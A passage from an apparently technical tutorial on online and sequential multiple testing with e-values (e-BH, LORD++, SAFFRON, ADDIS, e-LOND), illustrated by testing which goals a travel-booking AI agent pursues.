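An e-process can fall as well as rise, so a goal that e-BH has rejected may later return to the list. In the running example, e-BH rejects G1 to G5. Suppose the next scene lowers G4's e-value from 31 to 17.2 and leaves the others unchanged. Rejecting five goals requires the fifth-largest e-value to be at least 20, but it is now G4's 17.2. Rejecting four requires the fourth-largest to be at least 25, but it is now G5's 22. e-BH therefore rejects only G1, G2 and G3, and G5 returns to the list along with G4 even though the evidence against G5 has not changed.

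Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2026), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show that collecting more data can make an investigator miss rejections even when e-BH would have rejected nothing earlier. With two goals and α = 0.1, e-BH rejects one goal if its e-value reaches 20, or both if each reaches 10. If the e-values are 15 and 6 today and 8 and 14 tomorrow, e-BH rejects nothing on either day. If she had stopped collecting evidence on the first goal today, the e-values tomorrow would be 15 and 14, and e-BH would reject both.

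The same thing happened in real data when Tavyrikov and colleagues ran e-BH at α = 0.05 on gene measurements from 295 breast cancer patients, split into 100 groups that came in one by one. For many genes, e-BH rejected the hypothesis at one step but no longer rejected it at a later one.

Returning goals matter most to an investigator who publishes interim results. Stopped e-BH controls the FDR only for the list she holds when she stops. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) cautions that running e-BH on a first data set and again after a second does not control the overall FDR across both runs. In an example by de Heide with α = 0.5, a researcher first rejects one true and one false null hypothesis, so the false discovery proportion (FDP) is 1/2. A coin toss then decides whether she keeps only the true null on her list of rejections (FDP 1) or only the false one (FDP 0). Her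 expected FDP is 1/2 whenever she stops, but a reader who acts on whichever of the two lists has the higher FDP faces an expected FDP of 3/4, which is above α.

### Freezing a goal at the moment of rejection

The investigator can keep a rejected goal from returning by freezing its e-value when e-BH rejects it. On a shared record, she does this by setting the goal's q equal to the goal's own predictions from then on, so that every later factor is 1. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, prove that e-BH never reverses a rejection if only the goals not yet rejected receive new evidence. With G1 to G5 frozen, their e-values stay at or above 20 whatever happens to the others, so at least five goals always qualify and the cutoff cannot rise.

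Freezing also limits false rejections in interim lists. At any moment, the FDP is at most α/K times the sum of the frozen e-values of the true goals rejected so far. That sum never decreases, and its expected value never exceeds K₀, so the expected value of the highest FDP over the whole test is at most αK₀/K. De Heide proves more generally that the gap between the two error rates disappears if every set of rejections that was once valid stays valid.

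Freezing makes mistakes permanent. If the agent does want the lowest fare, the e-process for that goal, with q = 0.5, typically shrinks by about 31 percent per scene. If an unlucky run pushed it to 22, it would usually fall below 1 within about nine scenes, and without freezing the goal would be back on the list. An investigator who reports only once, at the end, should therefore let goals return, while one whose interim lists lead to action should freeze.

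Freezing at rejection doesn't help in the two-goal example, because e-BH had not yet rejected anything. The investigator may freeze a goal earlier, since e-BH accepts a different stopping time for each goal, but she has to decide at that moment. If she hopes for five rejections, she could freeze each goal once its e-value reaches 20. But if only four goals reach 20, each would need 25 to be rejected, and she might have no rejections at all.

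Freezing doesn't protect rejections by closed e-BH either, because they also depend on the e-values of goals still on the list. In the last section's example, the e-values were 18 and 2, and their mean of 10 was just enough to reject the first goal. If she freezes the first e-value at 18 and the second falls to 0.5, the mean drops to 9.25 and the first goal returns to the list.

### Using the highest value so far

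Tavyrikov and colleagues show that e-BH doesn't guarantee FDR control when each goal is given, without adjustment, the highest value its e-process has ever reached. Using this peak is safe for a single goal, because Ville's inequality covers it. It is also convenient, because rejections based on peaks never disappear, so the investigator never regrets collecting more data. Tavyrikov and colleagues call such a procedure carefree, and argue that e-processes should have an FDR guarantee of this kind.

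In their counterexample, two null hypotheses are both true. With probability 2α, both e-processes start at 1/(2α), and otherwise both start at 0. They then move like the pair in Hartog and Lei's counterexample, where at each step either both halve or one doubles while the other halves. Each has an expected value of 1 throughout. At α = 0.1, both start at 5 in a fifth of all runs, and e-BH makes a false rejection if either peak reaches 20 or both reach 10. The two processes never double in the same step, but they can peak at different times, and e-BH applied to the peaks counts both. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α. In the same example, closed e-BH applied to the peaks also fails to control the FDR, and averaging the peaks fails to control the family-wise error rate.

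The excess is small here, and it is zero if the e-processes are independent. The reciprocal of an e-process's peak is a valid p-value, so e-BH on peaks is then BH on independent p-values. Under arbitrary dependence, the worst-case factor for ten goals is again 2.93.

She has to shrink the peaks first, as with closed testing. The formula used there, √x − 1, is one example of an adjuster: an increasing function A, fixed in advance, for which

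∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1.

The weight 1/x² comes from Ville's inequality. Under a true null hypothesis, the peak reaches x with probability at most 1/x, and in the worst case its density is 1/x². The integral is therefore the adjusted peak's largest possible expected value. For A(x) = √x − 1, it is 2 − 1 = 1. Tavyrikov and colleagues prove that e-BH on adjusted peaks keeps the FDR at or below αK₀/K at every moment, however the peaks depend on one another, and a rejected goal stays rejected.

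Adjusting a peak shrinks it considerably. With √x − 1, it takes a peak of 441 to reach a cutoff of 20. Another adjuster, (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)², needs about 950 for the same cutoff, but it shrinks large peaks less. It reaches a cutoff of 100 at a peak of about 8,100, while √x − 1 needs 10,201. If the ten e-values in the running example were also the peaks, √x − 1 would turn 180 into 12.4 and 64 into 7, and e-BH would reject nothing.

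Tavyrikov and colleagues measured this loss in a simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses about normal means, 2,000 observations for each, and 10,000 repetitions. E-BH kept the false discovery rate below α with both adjusted and unadjusted peaks, but adjusting them lost an appreciable amount of power. The failure in the counterexample therefore needs an unusual kind of dependence. But an investigator whose goals share a record can't rule out such dependence, and freezing gives her lasting rejections without an adjuster.

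Adjusters are more useful when information may have leaked between batteries. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, prove that an adjuster makes an e-process from one filtration valid in any larger one. An investigator who inherits two batteries and can't tell whether answers passed between them can adjust both and run stopped e-BH on the results. Choe and Ramdas also prove that adjusters are in a sense necessary for this, so she shouldn't expect a general remedy that loses much less evidence. If she can establish that the batteries did not share answers, memory or training, she can skip the adjustment and avoid that loss.

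### Choosing the next scene from the evidence

An investigator with a limited budget will want to choose which scenes to run. If G6's e-value is 14 and needs to reach 16.7, she will look for scenes where G6 predicts something that the agent seems unlikely to do. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) studies this kind of choice. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a gambler uses earlier payouts to decide which arm to pull next. Here each arm stands for a hypothesis. The framework also covers pulling several arms at once, which is closer to the present case because one booking is evidence about many goals.

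If the e-processes are valid in a shared filtration, e-BH provably controls the FDR at level α, whatever rules the researcher uses to choose what to test next and when to stop. This is because each factor in an e-process has an expected value of 1 under the null hypothesis for any scene she picks before seeing the response. She may therefore drop scenes that have stopped being informative, write new ones, or concentrate on a single pair of goals.

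BH on p-values has no such guarantee. Xu, Wang and Ramdas show that adaptive choice and stopping raise BH's FDR bound to α(1 + log(1/α)), or 0.33 at α = 0.1, even when the observations for different hypotheses are independent. For ten goals, the general bound of 0.293 is slightly tighter. To keep the FDR bound at 0.1 on a very long list, she would have to run BH at a level of about 0.02.

The choice of scenes affects power. In simulations with 50 hypotheses, Lin and colleagues compared random choice, a greedy rule that always picks the unrejected hypothesis with the largest e-value, and their own rule, which also gives some weight to hypotheses with uncertain evidence. Their rule controlled the FDR throughout and rejected far more false null hypotheses than random choice did. It generally had more power than the greedy rule too, by a margin that grew over time.

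Choosing which responses to keep is different from choosing scenes. Suppose the investigator reruns a scene whenever an agent takes the left flight, and keeps only the second answer. An agent that wants the lowest fare and goes left 90 percent of the time would then appear to go right in 19 percent of scenes. With q = 0.5, the expected factor would be 1.40, and the product over ten scenes would have an expected value of about 29. A rerun is harmless only if the investigator records both answers.

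Choosing scenes adaptively can also magnify errors in the goal's rule for acting. Suppose the lowest-fare goal predicts 0.9 everywhere, but an agent with that goal takes the left flight 90 percent of the time in half the scenes and 85 percent in the other half. With q = 0.5 and scenes chosen at random, the e-value's expected growth factor is 1.11 per scene, which compounds to 2.9 over ten scenes. A selection rule that favors fast e-value growth will increasingly choose the scenes where the prediction is wrong. In those scenes the expected factor is 1.22, which compounds to 7.4 over ten. Lin and colleagues list misspecified models among the open problems for their method. Until someone solves this problem, an investigator who chooses scenes adaptively should also choose some at random and check that a goal's e-value grows in those before ruling the goal out.

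### What to fix before the first scene

With stopped e-BH, the investigator doesn't have to decide in advance how many scenes to run, in what order, or why to stop. She does have to write down other decisions before the agent makes its first booking, including the ten goals with their rules for acting, α, and any weights. She also needs a rule for computing q from the agent's earlier choices, preferably as code that has no access to the current choice.

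De Heide advises starting with the information set, which is everything that may influence the decision to stop. For the travel agent, the investigator should list the logs she will read during the test, including those of other batteries and any written plans. She should also state whether the agent's memory counts as part of the scene and which version of the model she is testing. The plan should specify in advance that if the model is updated during the test, new e-processes begin at 1.

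A scene that fails before the agent chooses, such as a booking page that crashes, can safely be left out of the record if the failure is unrelated to the choice the agent was about to make. If the agent's own action causes the crash, that action belongs in the record, and each goal needs a probability for it.

Finally, she should decide whether rejected goals may return. If she decides to freeze G5's e-value at 22 only after it has dropped to 12, she is using a past peak and would need an adjuster.

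The list of candidate goals must also stay fixed, because adding goals changes e-BH's thresholds. An investigator who expects to think of new goals during the test needs a procedure designed for a growing list.

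## Testing goals proposed one at a time with alpha-investing and LORD

An investigator who watches an agent keeps thinking of new goals to test. If the travel agent passes over two cheap flights that leave at dawn, she may wonder whether it avoids early departures. She can't say in advance how many goals she will think of, and if she reran e-BH each time she added one, the new goals could undo old rejections. In the running example, adding two goals with low e-values would raise the threshold for a fifth rejection from 20 to 24, and G5 would no longer be rejected.

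*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for testing hypotheses that arrive in a stream of unknown length, where the investigator must decide on each one before the next arrives. She gives the t-th goal a test level α_t, which may depend on her earlier decisions, and rejects the goal if its e-value reaches 1/α_t. The methods below were designed for p-values, but they also work with e-values because the reciprocal 1/E is a valid p-value.

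### Goals suggested by the behavior

Suppose the investigator invents a goal to explain ten choices she has already seen, and the goal gives each choice a probability of 0.9. With q = 0.5, its e-value on those ten scenes is 0.556¹⁰, or about 0.003. The goal survives only because she wrote it to fit those choices. She learns more if she starts a new e-process at 1 and counts only scenes she runs after writing the goal down. She may use all the earlier behavior to choose the goal and q, because each new factor still has an expected value of 1 given everything she has seen.

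Testing a goal on the behavior that suggested it can also cause false rejections. Suppose an agent wants the lowest fare on 20 kinds of trip and takes the cheap flight 90 percent of the time on each. The investigator runs ten scenes of each kind, picks the kind where the agent chose the expensive flight most often, and tests the partial goal "lowest fare on trips of this kind" on the same ten scenes. The e-value reaches 10 in 23 percent of such investigations, compared with 1.3 percent if she had picked the kind in advance.

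If only one goal can be true, this kind of selection does no harm, provided she wrote one rule for q before the first scene and uses it for every goal. The record then determines an e-value for every goal she could propose, including the true one. As with a fixed list, she makes a false rejection only if the true goal's e-value reaches 1/α, which has probability at most α however the behavior influenced her list. She can therefore test each new goal at a threshold of 10 on the old record, without any of the procedures in this section.

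The argument fails if she chooses q after seeing the record, for the reason given in the first section. If she wants a q tailored to the new goal, she needs fresh scenes. She should also start only one e-process per goal. If a true goal survives and she restarts its e-process at 1 on new scenes, the risk of rejecting it can rise from 10 to 19 percent. Continuing the old e-process avoids this.

The procedures below are for lists where several null hypotheses may be true, such as a growing list of partial goals or of goals tested on several models.

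### Alpha-investing

The simplest online method, alpha-spending, divides α among the goals in advance. If goal t is tested at level α_t = α/(t(t + 1)), the levels never add up to more than α, however long the list becomes. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most α under any dependence. However, the e-value needed to reject a goal, 1/α_t, rises with each new goal. At α = 0.1, it is 20 for the first goal, 60 for the second and 1,100 for the tenth.

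In *Alpha-Investing* (2008), Foster and Stine let the investigator regain some of the budget. She starts with some "alpha-wealth" and may test the next goal at any level a for which a/(1 − a) is no more than her current wealth. Her wealth falls by a/(1 − a) if she doesn't reject the goal and rises, usually by α, if she does.

Suppose α = 0.05 and her initial wealth is also 0.05. She tests the first goal at level 0.02, which requires an e-value of at least 50 for rejection, and fails to reject it. This reduces her wealth by 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, to 0.0296. If she rejects the next goal, her wealth rises by 0.05, to 0.0796.

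The deduction a/(1 − a) balances the risk of a false rejection. Let R and V be the numbers of rejections and false rejections so far, let W be the current wealth and W_0 the initial wealth, and let B = αR − V − W.

1. If the null hypothesis is true, a rejection adds α to both αR and W and adds 1 to V, so B falls by 1. A failure to reject raises B by a/(1 − a). The probability of rejection is at most a, so the expected change is at least −a + (1 − a)·a/(1 − a) = 0.
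2. If the null hypothesis is false, a rejection leaves B unchanged and a failure raises it.
3. B therefore never falls on average. It starts at −W_0, and W is never negative, so 𝔼[V] ≤ α𝔼[R] + W_0.

With an initial wealth of α, this gives

𝔼[V]/(𝔼[R] + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the modified false discovery rate (mFDR). It is a ratio of two expected values, whereas the FDR is the expected value of the ratio V/R computed in each investigation.

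The mFDR and the FDR can differ widely. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, simulated 3,000 tests, with 2,700 true null hypotheses and 300 false ones whose statistics were strongly correlated. Rejecting every hypothesis whose statistic was more than 3 from zero kept the mFDR below 0.2, but the FDR was above 0.6. About seven of the rejections in a typical run were false. In a few runs, most of the 300 false hypotheses crossed the cutoff together, which raised the average number of rejections and kept the mFDR low. In many others hardly any did, so most of the rejections in those runs were false. An investigator with one agent and one record can't tell which kind of run she is in.

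Alpha-investing also gives a single true goal little protection. With α and the initial wealth both at 0.1, nine rejections in a row bring her wealth to 1.0, and she may then test the tenth goal at level 0.5. An e-value of 2 would be enough to reject it, and G8, the highest commission, has an e-value of exactly 2. She can prevent this by never testing at a level above α. The mFDR guarantee still holds, because she may choose any level her wealth allows.

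### LORD and LORD++

Aharoni and Rosset separated the price of a test from its level in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013). At each step the investigator pays a price φ_t and, if she rejects, receives a payout ψ_t:

W(t) = W(t − 1) − φ_t + R_t·ψ_t,

where R_t is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise. She can't pay more than she has. A cap on the payout, which depends on the price and the level, ensures that she loses wealth on average whenever she tests a true null hypothesis.

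Javanmard and Montanari's LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") is a rule of this kind in which each test uses up wealth equal to its level. The investigator fixes a decreasing sequence γ_1, γ_2, … that adds up to 1. She spends a fraction γ_t of her initial wealth on the t-th test, and a fraction γ_k of the reward from each rejection on the k-th test after that rejection. Javanmard and Montanari proved that LORD controls the FDR itself when the p-values are independent and the initial wealth plus the reward for one rejection is at most α.

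Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, showed that every payout after the first can be the full α. In their version, LORD++, the level is

α_t = w_0·γ_t + (α − w_0)·γ_{t−τ₁} + α·Σ_{j≥2} γ_{t−τⱼ},

where w_0 is the initial wealth, τⱼ is the position of the j-th rejection, and only rejections before t count. The first payout is smaller because the first rejection doesn't increase the denominator of the false discovery proportion, which counts as 1 whether there are no rejections or one.

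With α = 0.1, w_0 = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the first level is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025, so she rejects the first goal if its e-value is at least 40. If she doesn't reject it, the second level is 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.0083, and the threshold rises to 120. If she then rejects the second goal, the third level is 0.05 × 1/12 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.0292, and the threshold drops to 34.3.

These levels never add up to more than α·max(R, 1), which leads to both guarantees. If each true null hypothesis is rejected with probability at most α_t given the earlier decisions, then 𝔼[V] is at most the expected sum of the levels, and so at most α𝔼[max(R, 1)]. This bounds a slightly stricter version of the mFDR. The FDR is harder to bound because it divides each false rejection by R, which includes later rejections that may depend on it. Ramdas and colleagues handle this by setting one p-value to 0, as in the proof for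 BH. Their argument requires independent p-values and monotone levels, meaning that an extra rejection never lowers a later level.

LORD++ also has e-BH's per-goal guarantee under any dependence, because α_t never exceeds α. Each term in the formula for α_t uses a different member of the sequence γ, and no coefficient is larger than α.

### How the order of the goals matters

Suppose she tests each of the ten goals on its own fresh scenes and gets the e-values from the running example. The table shows LORD++ with the settings above for two orders of the goals, with e-values in brackets.

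| Test | Strongest first | Threshold | Weakest first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 (180) | 40 | G10 (0.3) | 40 |
| 2 | G2 (64) | 30 | G9 (0.8) | 120 |
| 3 | G3 (40) | 16 | G8 (2) | 240 |
| 4 | G4 (31) | 13.6 | G7 (6) | 400 |
| 5 | G5 (22) | 12.6 | G6 (14) | 600 |
| 6 | G6 (14) | 12.1 | G5 (22) | 840 |
| 7 | G7 (6) | 11.7 | G4 (31) | 1,120 |
| 8 | G8 (2) | 26.8 | G3 (40) | 1,440 |
| 9 | G9 (0.8) | 45.3 | G2 (64) | 1,800 |
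| 10 | G10 (0.3) | 67.1 | G1 (180) | 2,200 |

In the first order she rejects G1 to G6, one more than e-BH. In the second she rejects nothing, not even G1.

She cannot sort the goals by the e-values she is about to use, because the guarantees require her to set each level before she sees the evidence. She can use separate pilot scenes to judge which goals look easiest to reject. Javanmard and Montanari simulated this approach with 3,000 hypotheses at α = 0.05, sorting them by a second, independent set of noisy measurements. When few null hypotheses were false, sorting raised the power of LORD by as much as 20 percent, or 30 percent with less noisy measurements. LORD then had more power than an improved version of BH that uses all the p-values at once. This advantage disappeared when more than about 15 percent of the null hypotheses were false, or 25 percent with the less noisy measurements.

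Easy rejections can also allow later ones on weaker evidence, which Ramdas and colleagues call piggybacking. They simulated 1,000 tests in which most null hypotheses were false, followed by 1,000 in which most were true. LORD++ made a burst of false rejections after the change, even though the FDR over the whole stream stayed under control. Putting 30 absurd goals at the front of a list of candidates has the same effect. After 30 rejections, the threshold for the next goal is 10.3.

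The opposite problem is "alpha-death", in which a long run without rejections uses up nearly all the wealth. After 20 tests without a rejection at the settings above, the next goal needs an e-value of 9,240 to be rejected. Ramdas and colleagues suggest giving old rejections less weight, pausing when the wealth runs low and eventually starting again with a new budget. This suits a company that tests versions of its website, because old results lose their relevance, but it suits candidate goals less well, because wrongly ruling out an agent's goal does as much harm early in the list as late.

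If the investigator can run more scenes, a better remedy is to continue the e-process until it reaches the threshold, which she can do because the level is fixed before the test begins. E-values against a false goal typically grow exponentially, so reaching a threshold of 9,240 takes only about four times as many scenes as reaching a threshold of 10. In the first section's example, where the agent takes the left flight 80 percent of the time instead of 90, she would need about 206 scenes rather than 52.

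Ramdas and colleagues recommend a sequence γ that falls slowly, which suits streams of thousands of tests. With this sequence and w_0 = 0.05, the first goal needs an e-value of about 400. For a few dozen goals, a steeper sequence such as 1/(t(t + 1)) is more useful.

### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ counts the level α_t of every test toward its estimate of false rejections, including tests of false null hypotheses, where a rejection can't be an error. SAFFRON, introduced in 2018, reduces this overcounting by estimating how many null hypotheses are true. It counts a test only if the p-value is above a cutoff λ, and then adds α_t/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, a uniformly distributed p-value is above the cutoff half the time and then adds 2α_t, so a true null hypothesis still adds α_t on average. A false null hypothesis usually produces a small p-value and adds nothing.

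ADDIS, from 2019, also discards large p-values. In a simple version, the investigator ignores every p-value above 0.5 and doubles the rest. This saves wealth when the p-values for true null hypotheses tend to be larger than a uniform distribution would produce.

Robertson and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 1,000 independent one-sided tests at α = 0.05, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The test statistics were centered near −0.5 for true null hypotheses and near 3 for false ones. Alpha-spending rejected less than 20 percent of the false null hypotheses in every setting. LORD++ had much more power than alpha-spending unless false null hypotheses were very rare, but always had less than BH, which an investigator can't use on a stream of hypotheses. SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ when over 5 percent of the null hypotheses were false, and more than BH when over half were.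 ADDIS had more power than BH once about 20 percent were false. All these methods kept the FDR below 0.05, while testing every hypothesis at 0.05 without correction produced an FDR of 0.65 when 1 percent of the null hypotheses were false.

These gains may not carry over to reciprocals of e-values. In the ten-scene test of the lowest-fare goal with q = 0.5, the reciprocal is above 0.5 in 93 percent of runs if the goal is true, so SAFFRON would charge almost twice α_t on average. ADDIS would discard most of these values, but its guarantee also requires that, among true-null p-values of at most 0.5, the doubled value be a valid p-value. This requirement fails here because four right-hand flights give a doubled value of 0.109, and 18 percent of the runs it keeps have a doubled value at least that small.

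Robertson and colleagues observed that SAFFRON and ADDIS can also test at levels above α. Both procedures therefore lack the per-goal guarantee of LORD++ unless the investigator caps the levels.

### Which assumptions give which guarantee

The central condition, conditional super-uniformity, is that for every true null hypothesis

P(P_t ≤ α_t | the information used to set α_t) ≤ α_t.

In words, the p-value must remain valid given whatever determined its level. For LORD++ that is the list of earlier decisions.

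| Procedure | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | none about dependence | FWER |
| Alpha-investing, LORD, LORD++, SAFFRON | conditional super-uniformity | mFDR |
| LORD, LORD++, SAFFRON with monotone levels | true-null p-values independent of each other and of all other p-values | FDR |
| LORD++, SAFFRON with monotone levels | conditional super-uniformity and positive dependence | FDR |
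| ADDIS | as for SAFFRON in the second and third rows, plus its extra requirement on large p-values | mFDR or FDR |

The result for positive dependence comes from Fisher (2021), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*. Fisher also shows that conditional super-uniformity is restrictive, since a continuous p-value can satisfy it only if it is independent of the information used to set its level, or is less powerful than another p-value that is independent of that information.

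Goals tested on the same transcripts easily violate the condition. Suppose ten goals make identical, correct predictions and share a q, and their common e-value is 40 with probability 0.025 and 0 otherwise. LORD++ starts with a threshold of 40, so it falsely rejects the first goal with probability 0.025, as intended. But that rejection adds alpha-wealth, which lowers the next threshold, so the second goal is rejected too because its e-value is also 40. The investigator therefore rejects either all ten goals or none. The expected number of false rejections is 0.25 and the expected value of max(R, 1) is 1.225, so the mFDR is 0.20, twice the limit. The FDR is only 0.025 in this example, but the theorems that guarantee FDR control don't cover such a list. Opposing goals, such as the lowest fare and the highest commission, also violate Fisher's assumption of positive dependence.

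Fresh scenes for each goal restore the condition if the agent has fixed weights and no memory of earlier scenes. The new e-value then still has an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier results, so its reciprocal is valid at whatever level the investigator has set. This gives mFDR control but doesn't automatically give FDR control. Javanmard and Montanari point out that p-values can also become dependent when earlier outcomes influence the choice of the next hypothesis, as they do when an investigator invents goals in response to her results.

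If collecting fresh scenes for every goal is impractical, she can test goals in batches, which Fisher credits to Zrnic and colleagues. She might propose five goals on Monday and test them all on Tuesday's transcripts, setting the five levels from rejections made by Monday evening. Tuesday's rejections don't raise any levels until Wednesday. The mFDR guarantee then holds even if tests within a batch are dependent, as long as the batches are independent of each other.

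Javanmard and Montanari also modified LORD to control the FDR under any dependence. The modified rule discounts wealth by the total number of tests so far instead of the number since the last rejection. It also lowers the levels by a factor that grows like 1 + log t, which is about 3.3 at the tenth goal (t = 10). Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, developed e-LOND, which uses e-values and needs no such logarithmic factor.

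When she reports her results also matters. The FDR guarantees above hold if she fixes the number of goals in advance, but Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2026), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, note that such guarantees don't generally extend to stopping times that depend on the data. Fisher proves FDR control for some of these stopping times, such as stopping after a set number of rejections. Foster and Stine's mFDR guarantee holds at any stopping time.

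Even where the FDR guarantee holds, the false discovery proportion on a short list can be far from its average. Javanmard and Montanari ran alpha-investing at α = 0.05 on 1,000 independent tests, the first 100 of which had false null hypotheses. In 13 percent of runs, the false discovery proportion exceeded 0.15, three times the nominal level. They advise extra caution when there are few hypotheses or strong correlations, and a list of candidate goals often has both. If the investigator intends to act on each rejection, alpha-spending is safer, and she can recover some of the lost power by running more scenes for each goal.

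## Testing a stream of goals with e-values under arbitrary dependence

Suppose the investigator starts testing on Monday whether the travel agent avoids dawn departures. On Tuesday, before that test ends, she starts an e-process on the scenes still to come to test whether the agent also avoids a particular airport. From then on the two tests share scenes. If she rejects the first goal, LORD++ raises the test level for the second, but the choices that led to the rejection are also part of the evidence on the second goal. This violates LORD++'s requirement that the evidence on a goal stay valid given whatever set its level. Xu and Ramdas expect such overlaps wherever observations and hypotheses both arrive over time, and their procedure, e-LOND, allows for them.

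### From LOND to e-LOND

LOND ("levels based on number of discoveries") is an earlier rule for p-values by Javanmard and Montanari. The investigator fixes nonnegative weights γ_1, γ_2, … that add up to at most 1, and tests the t-th goal at level

α_t = αγ_t(R + 1),

where R is the number of goals she has rejected so far. Unlike LORD, the rule ignores how long ago those rejections happened. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR) if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. A reshaped version, r-LOND, works under any dependence but replaces R + 1 with a smaller number. The usual choice divides R + 1 by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, much as BY corrects BH. At the tenth goal, this lowers the level by a factor of 2.93.

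E-LOND uses the same levels α_t as LOND, needs no correction for dependence, and rejects the t-th goal if its e-value E_t is at least 1/α_t. In the proof, R_t is the number of rejections among the first t goals, and N is the set of goals whose null hypotheses are true.

1. If e-LOND rejects goal i, then α_iE_i ≥ 1, and the final count R_t is at least R_{i−1} + 1.
2. Therefore 1{i rejected}/R_t ≤ α_iE_i/(R_{i−1} + 1) = αγ_iE_i.
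3. Adding up over the true goals gives FDP ≤ α Σ γ_iE_i, where i runs over the goals in N up to t.
4. Taking expected values gives FDR ≤ α Σ γ_i ≤ α.

The number of earlier rejections cancels in line 2. That number was the only link between goal i's level and the evidence on other goals, so dependence between the goals' evidence doesn't matter.

Each e-value must still be valid by itself, which limits how the investigator can use behavior she observed before proposing a goal. When she invents goals in response to what she sees, both her list of goals and the set of true null hypotheses are random. Xu and Ramdas extend the proof to this case, where it is enough for E_i, counted as 0 if goal i is false, to have an expected value of at most 1. An e-process that starts after she writes the goal down meets this requirement. If an e-value doesn't meet it, no choice of test levels can correct for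 that.

### The thresholds in practice

With α = 0.1 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the threshold for the t-th goal is 10t(t + 1)/(R + 1). This equals 10(t + 1) if the investigator has rejected every earlier goal and 10t(t + 1) if she has rejected none. The threshold is therefore 20 for the first goal and between 110 and 1,100 for the tenth.

The higher figure is easier to reach than it looks if she can run more scenes. An e-process that typically reaches 10 in 52 scenes, as in the first section's example, reaches 110 in about 106 scenes and 1,100 in about 158.

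With the ten e-values of the running example ordered strongest first, the thresholds for the first four goals are 20, 30, 40 and 50. E-LOND rejects only G1, G2 and G3, and G3's e-value of 40 exactly meets its threshold. R-LOND, applied to the reciprocals of the e-values, would reject only G1 and G2. If the weakest goal comes first, neither procedure rejects any goals. LORD++ rejected six goals in the favorable order, but each goal had its own fresh scenes in that case. Here all ten goals can share one record, provided she wrote down the goals and the rules for q before seeing it.

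Equal weights suit an investigator who can cap the length of her list. With γ_t = 1/10 for ten goals, the threshold is 100/(R + 1). E-LOND then rejects G1 to G5 in the favorable order, as many as e-BH rejects, and still rejects G1 in the unfavorable order. But she can't test an eleventh goal, because the first ten use all the weight.

The steep weights protect a single true goal more strongly. Since R is at most t − 1, the chance of wrongly rejecting the t-th goal is at most α/(t + 1). If three goals can be true together, the family-wise error rate is at most 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.108, compared with the limit of 0.3 for e-BH.

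### SupFDR and the worst moment in the stream

An investigator who tests a stream of goals has a new list of rejections after every decision, and someone may act on any of them. The SupFDR is the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion (FDP) that any of these lists reaches:

SupFDR = 𝔼[max over t of FDP_t].

The FDR guarantees for LORD++ in the last section hold after a number of goals fixed in advance. A limit on the SupFDR also covers stopping times, because the FDP when she stops is never more than the highest FDP of the whole stream. She can stop after the third rejection, or when the developer asks for a report, without weakening the guarantee.

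Fischer and colleagues prove that e-LOND keeps the SupFDR at or below α under arbitrary dependence. This follows from line 3 of the proof, where the sum on the right gains a nonnegative term whenever a true goal joins the stream and never loses one, so its final value also bounds the FDP at every earlier moment. They prove the same for r-LOND. For LOND with positively dependent p-values, they bound the SupFDR by α(1 + log(1/α)), which is 0.33 at α = 0.1.

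E-LOND's FDR bound of α cannot be lowered in general. Xu and Ramdas construct a stream of true null hypotheses in which at most one e-value is above 0, and that e-value exactly equals its threshold. The FDR of e-LOND then approaches α as the stream grows. For ten goals with the steep weights, the FDR would be 0.091.

### E-LOND compared with r-LOND and LORD

Xu and Ramdas simulated streams of 1,000 hypotheses at α = 0.3, with 200 observations for each and 500 trials per setting. Each null hypothesis was that the mean of a bounded measurement was at most zero. Hypotheses within L places of each other in the stream had correlated data. E-LOND rejected more false null hypotheses than r-LOND at every L.

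They also ran LORD*, a version of LORD that ignores rejections whose evidence may depend on the current test. The investigator has to know L in advance, and LORD* loses power as L grows because it can use fewer rejections. LORD* had more power than e-LOND when L was small, but e-LOND had more once L reached about 250 with strong effects, or 150 with weaker ones. An investigator may therefore do better with LORD* if only a few neighboring goals share scenes and she knows which. If every goal shares the same record, LORD* cannot use any earlier rejections.

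In a second simulation at α = 0.05, the data for all hypotheses came from one finite population, sampled without replacement. E-LOND again had more power than r-LOND, whether 10 or 90 percent of the null hypotheses were false.

The order was reversed on real data, where Xu and Ramdas used both rules to pick out compounds likely to bind to an HIV protein and e-LOND found fewer than r-LOND. The e-values in this test could take only two values, 0 or a number usually just short of e-LOND's threshold. Randomly rounding the e-values gave e-LOND the most power of the methods compared, but it makes the result depend on a random draw. A likelihood ratio built up over many scenes can take many values, so tests of candidate goals are less prone to e-values that repeatedly fall just short of the threshold.

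### e-GAI and its versions of LORD and SAFFRON

In e-LOND, test t uses αγ_t of the error budget, an amount fixed before the stream begins. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, let the amount depend on earlier results. Test t uses α_t/(R + 1), and the levels α_t can follow any rule that keeps the total used from exceeding α. A rejection raises R, so a later test at the same level uses less of the budget, but unlike in LORD, it never adds to the budget.

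Their version of LORD, e-LORD, sets

α_t = ω_t × (remaining budget) × (R + 1),

where ω_t is the share of the remaining budget that the investigator spends on test t. The share starts at a chosen value ω_1. It rises after each goal she fails to reject and falls after each rejection, in steps that become smaller. Zhang and colleagues call this risk aversion, because every rejection might be false and she can't tell how many more errors it may bring with it.

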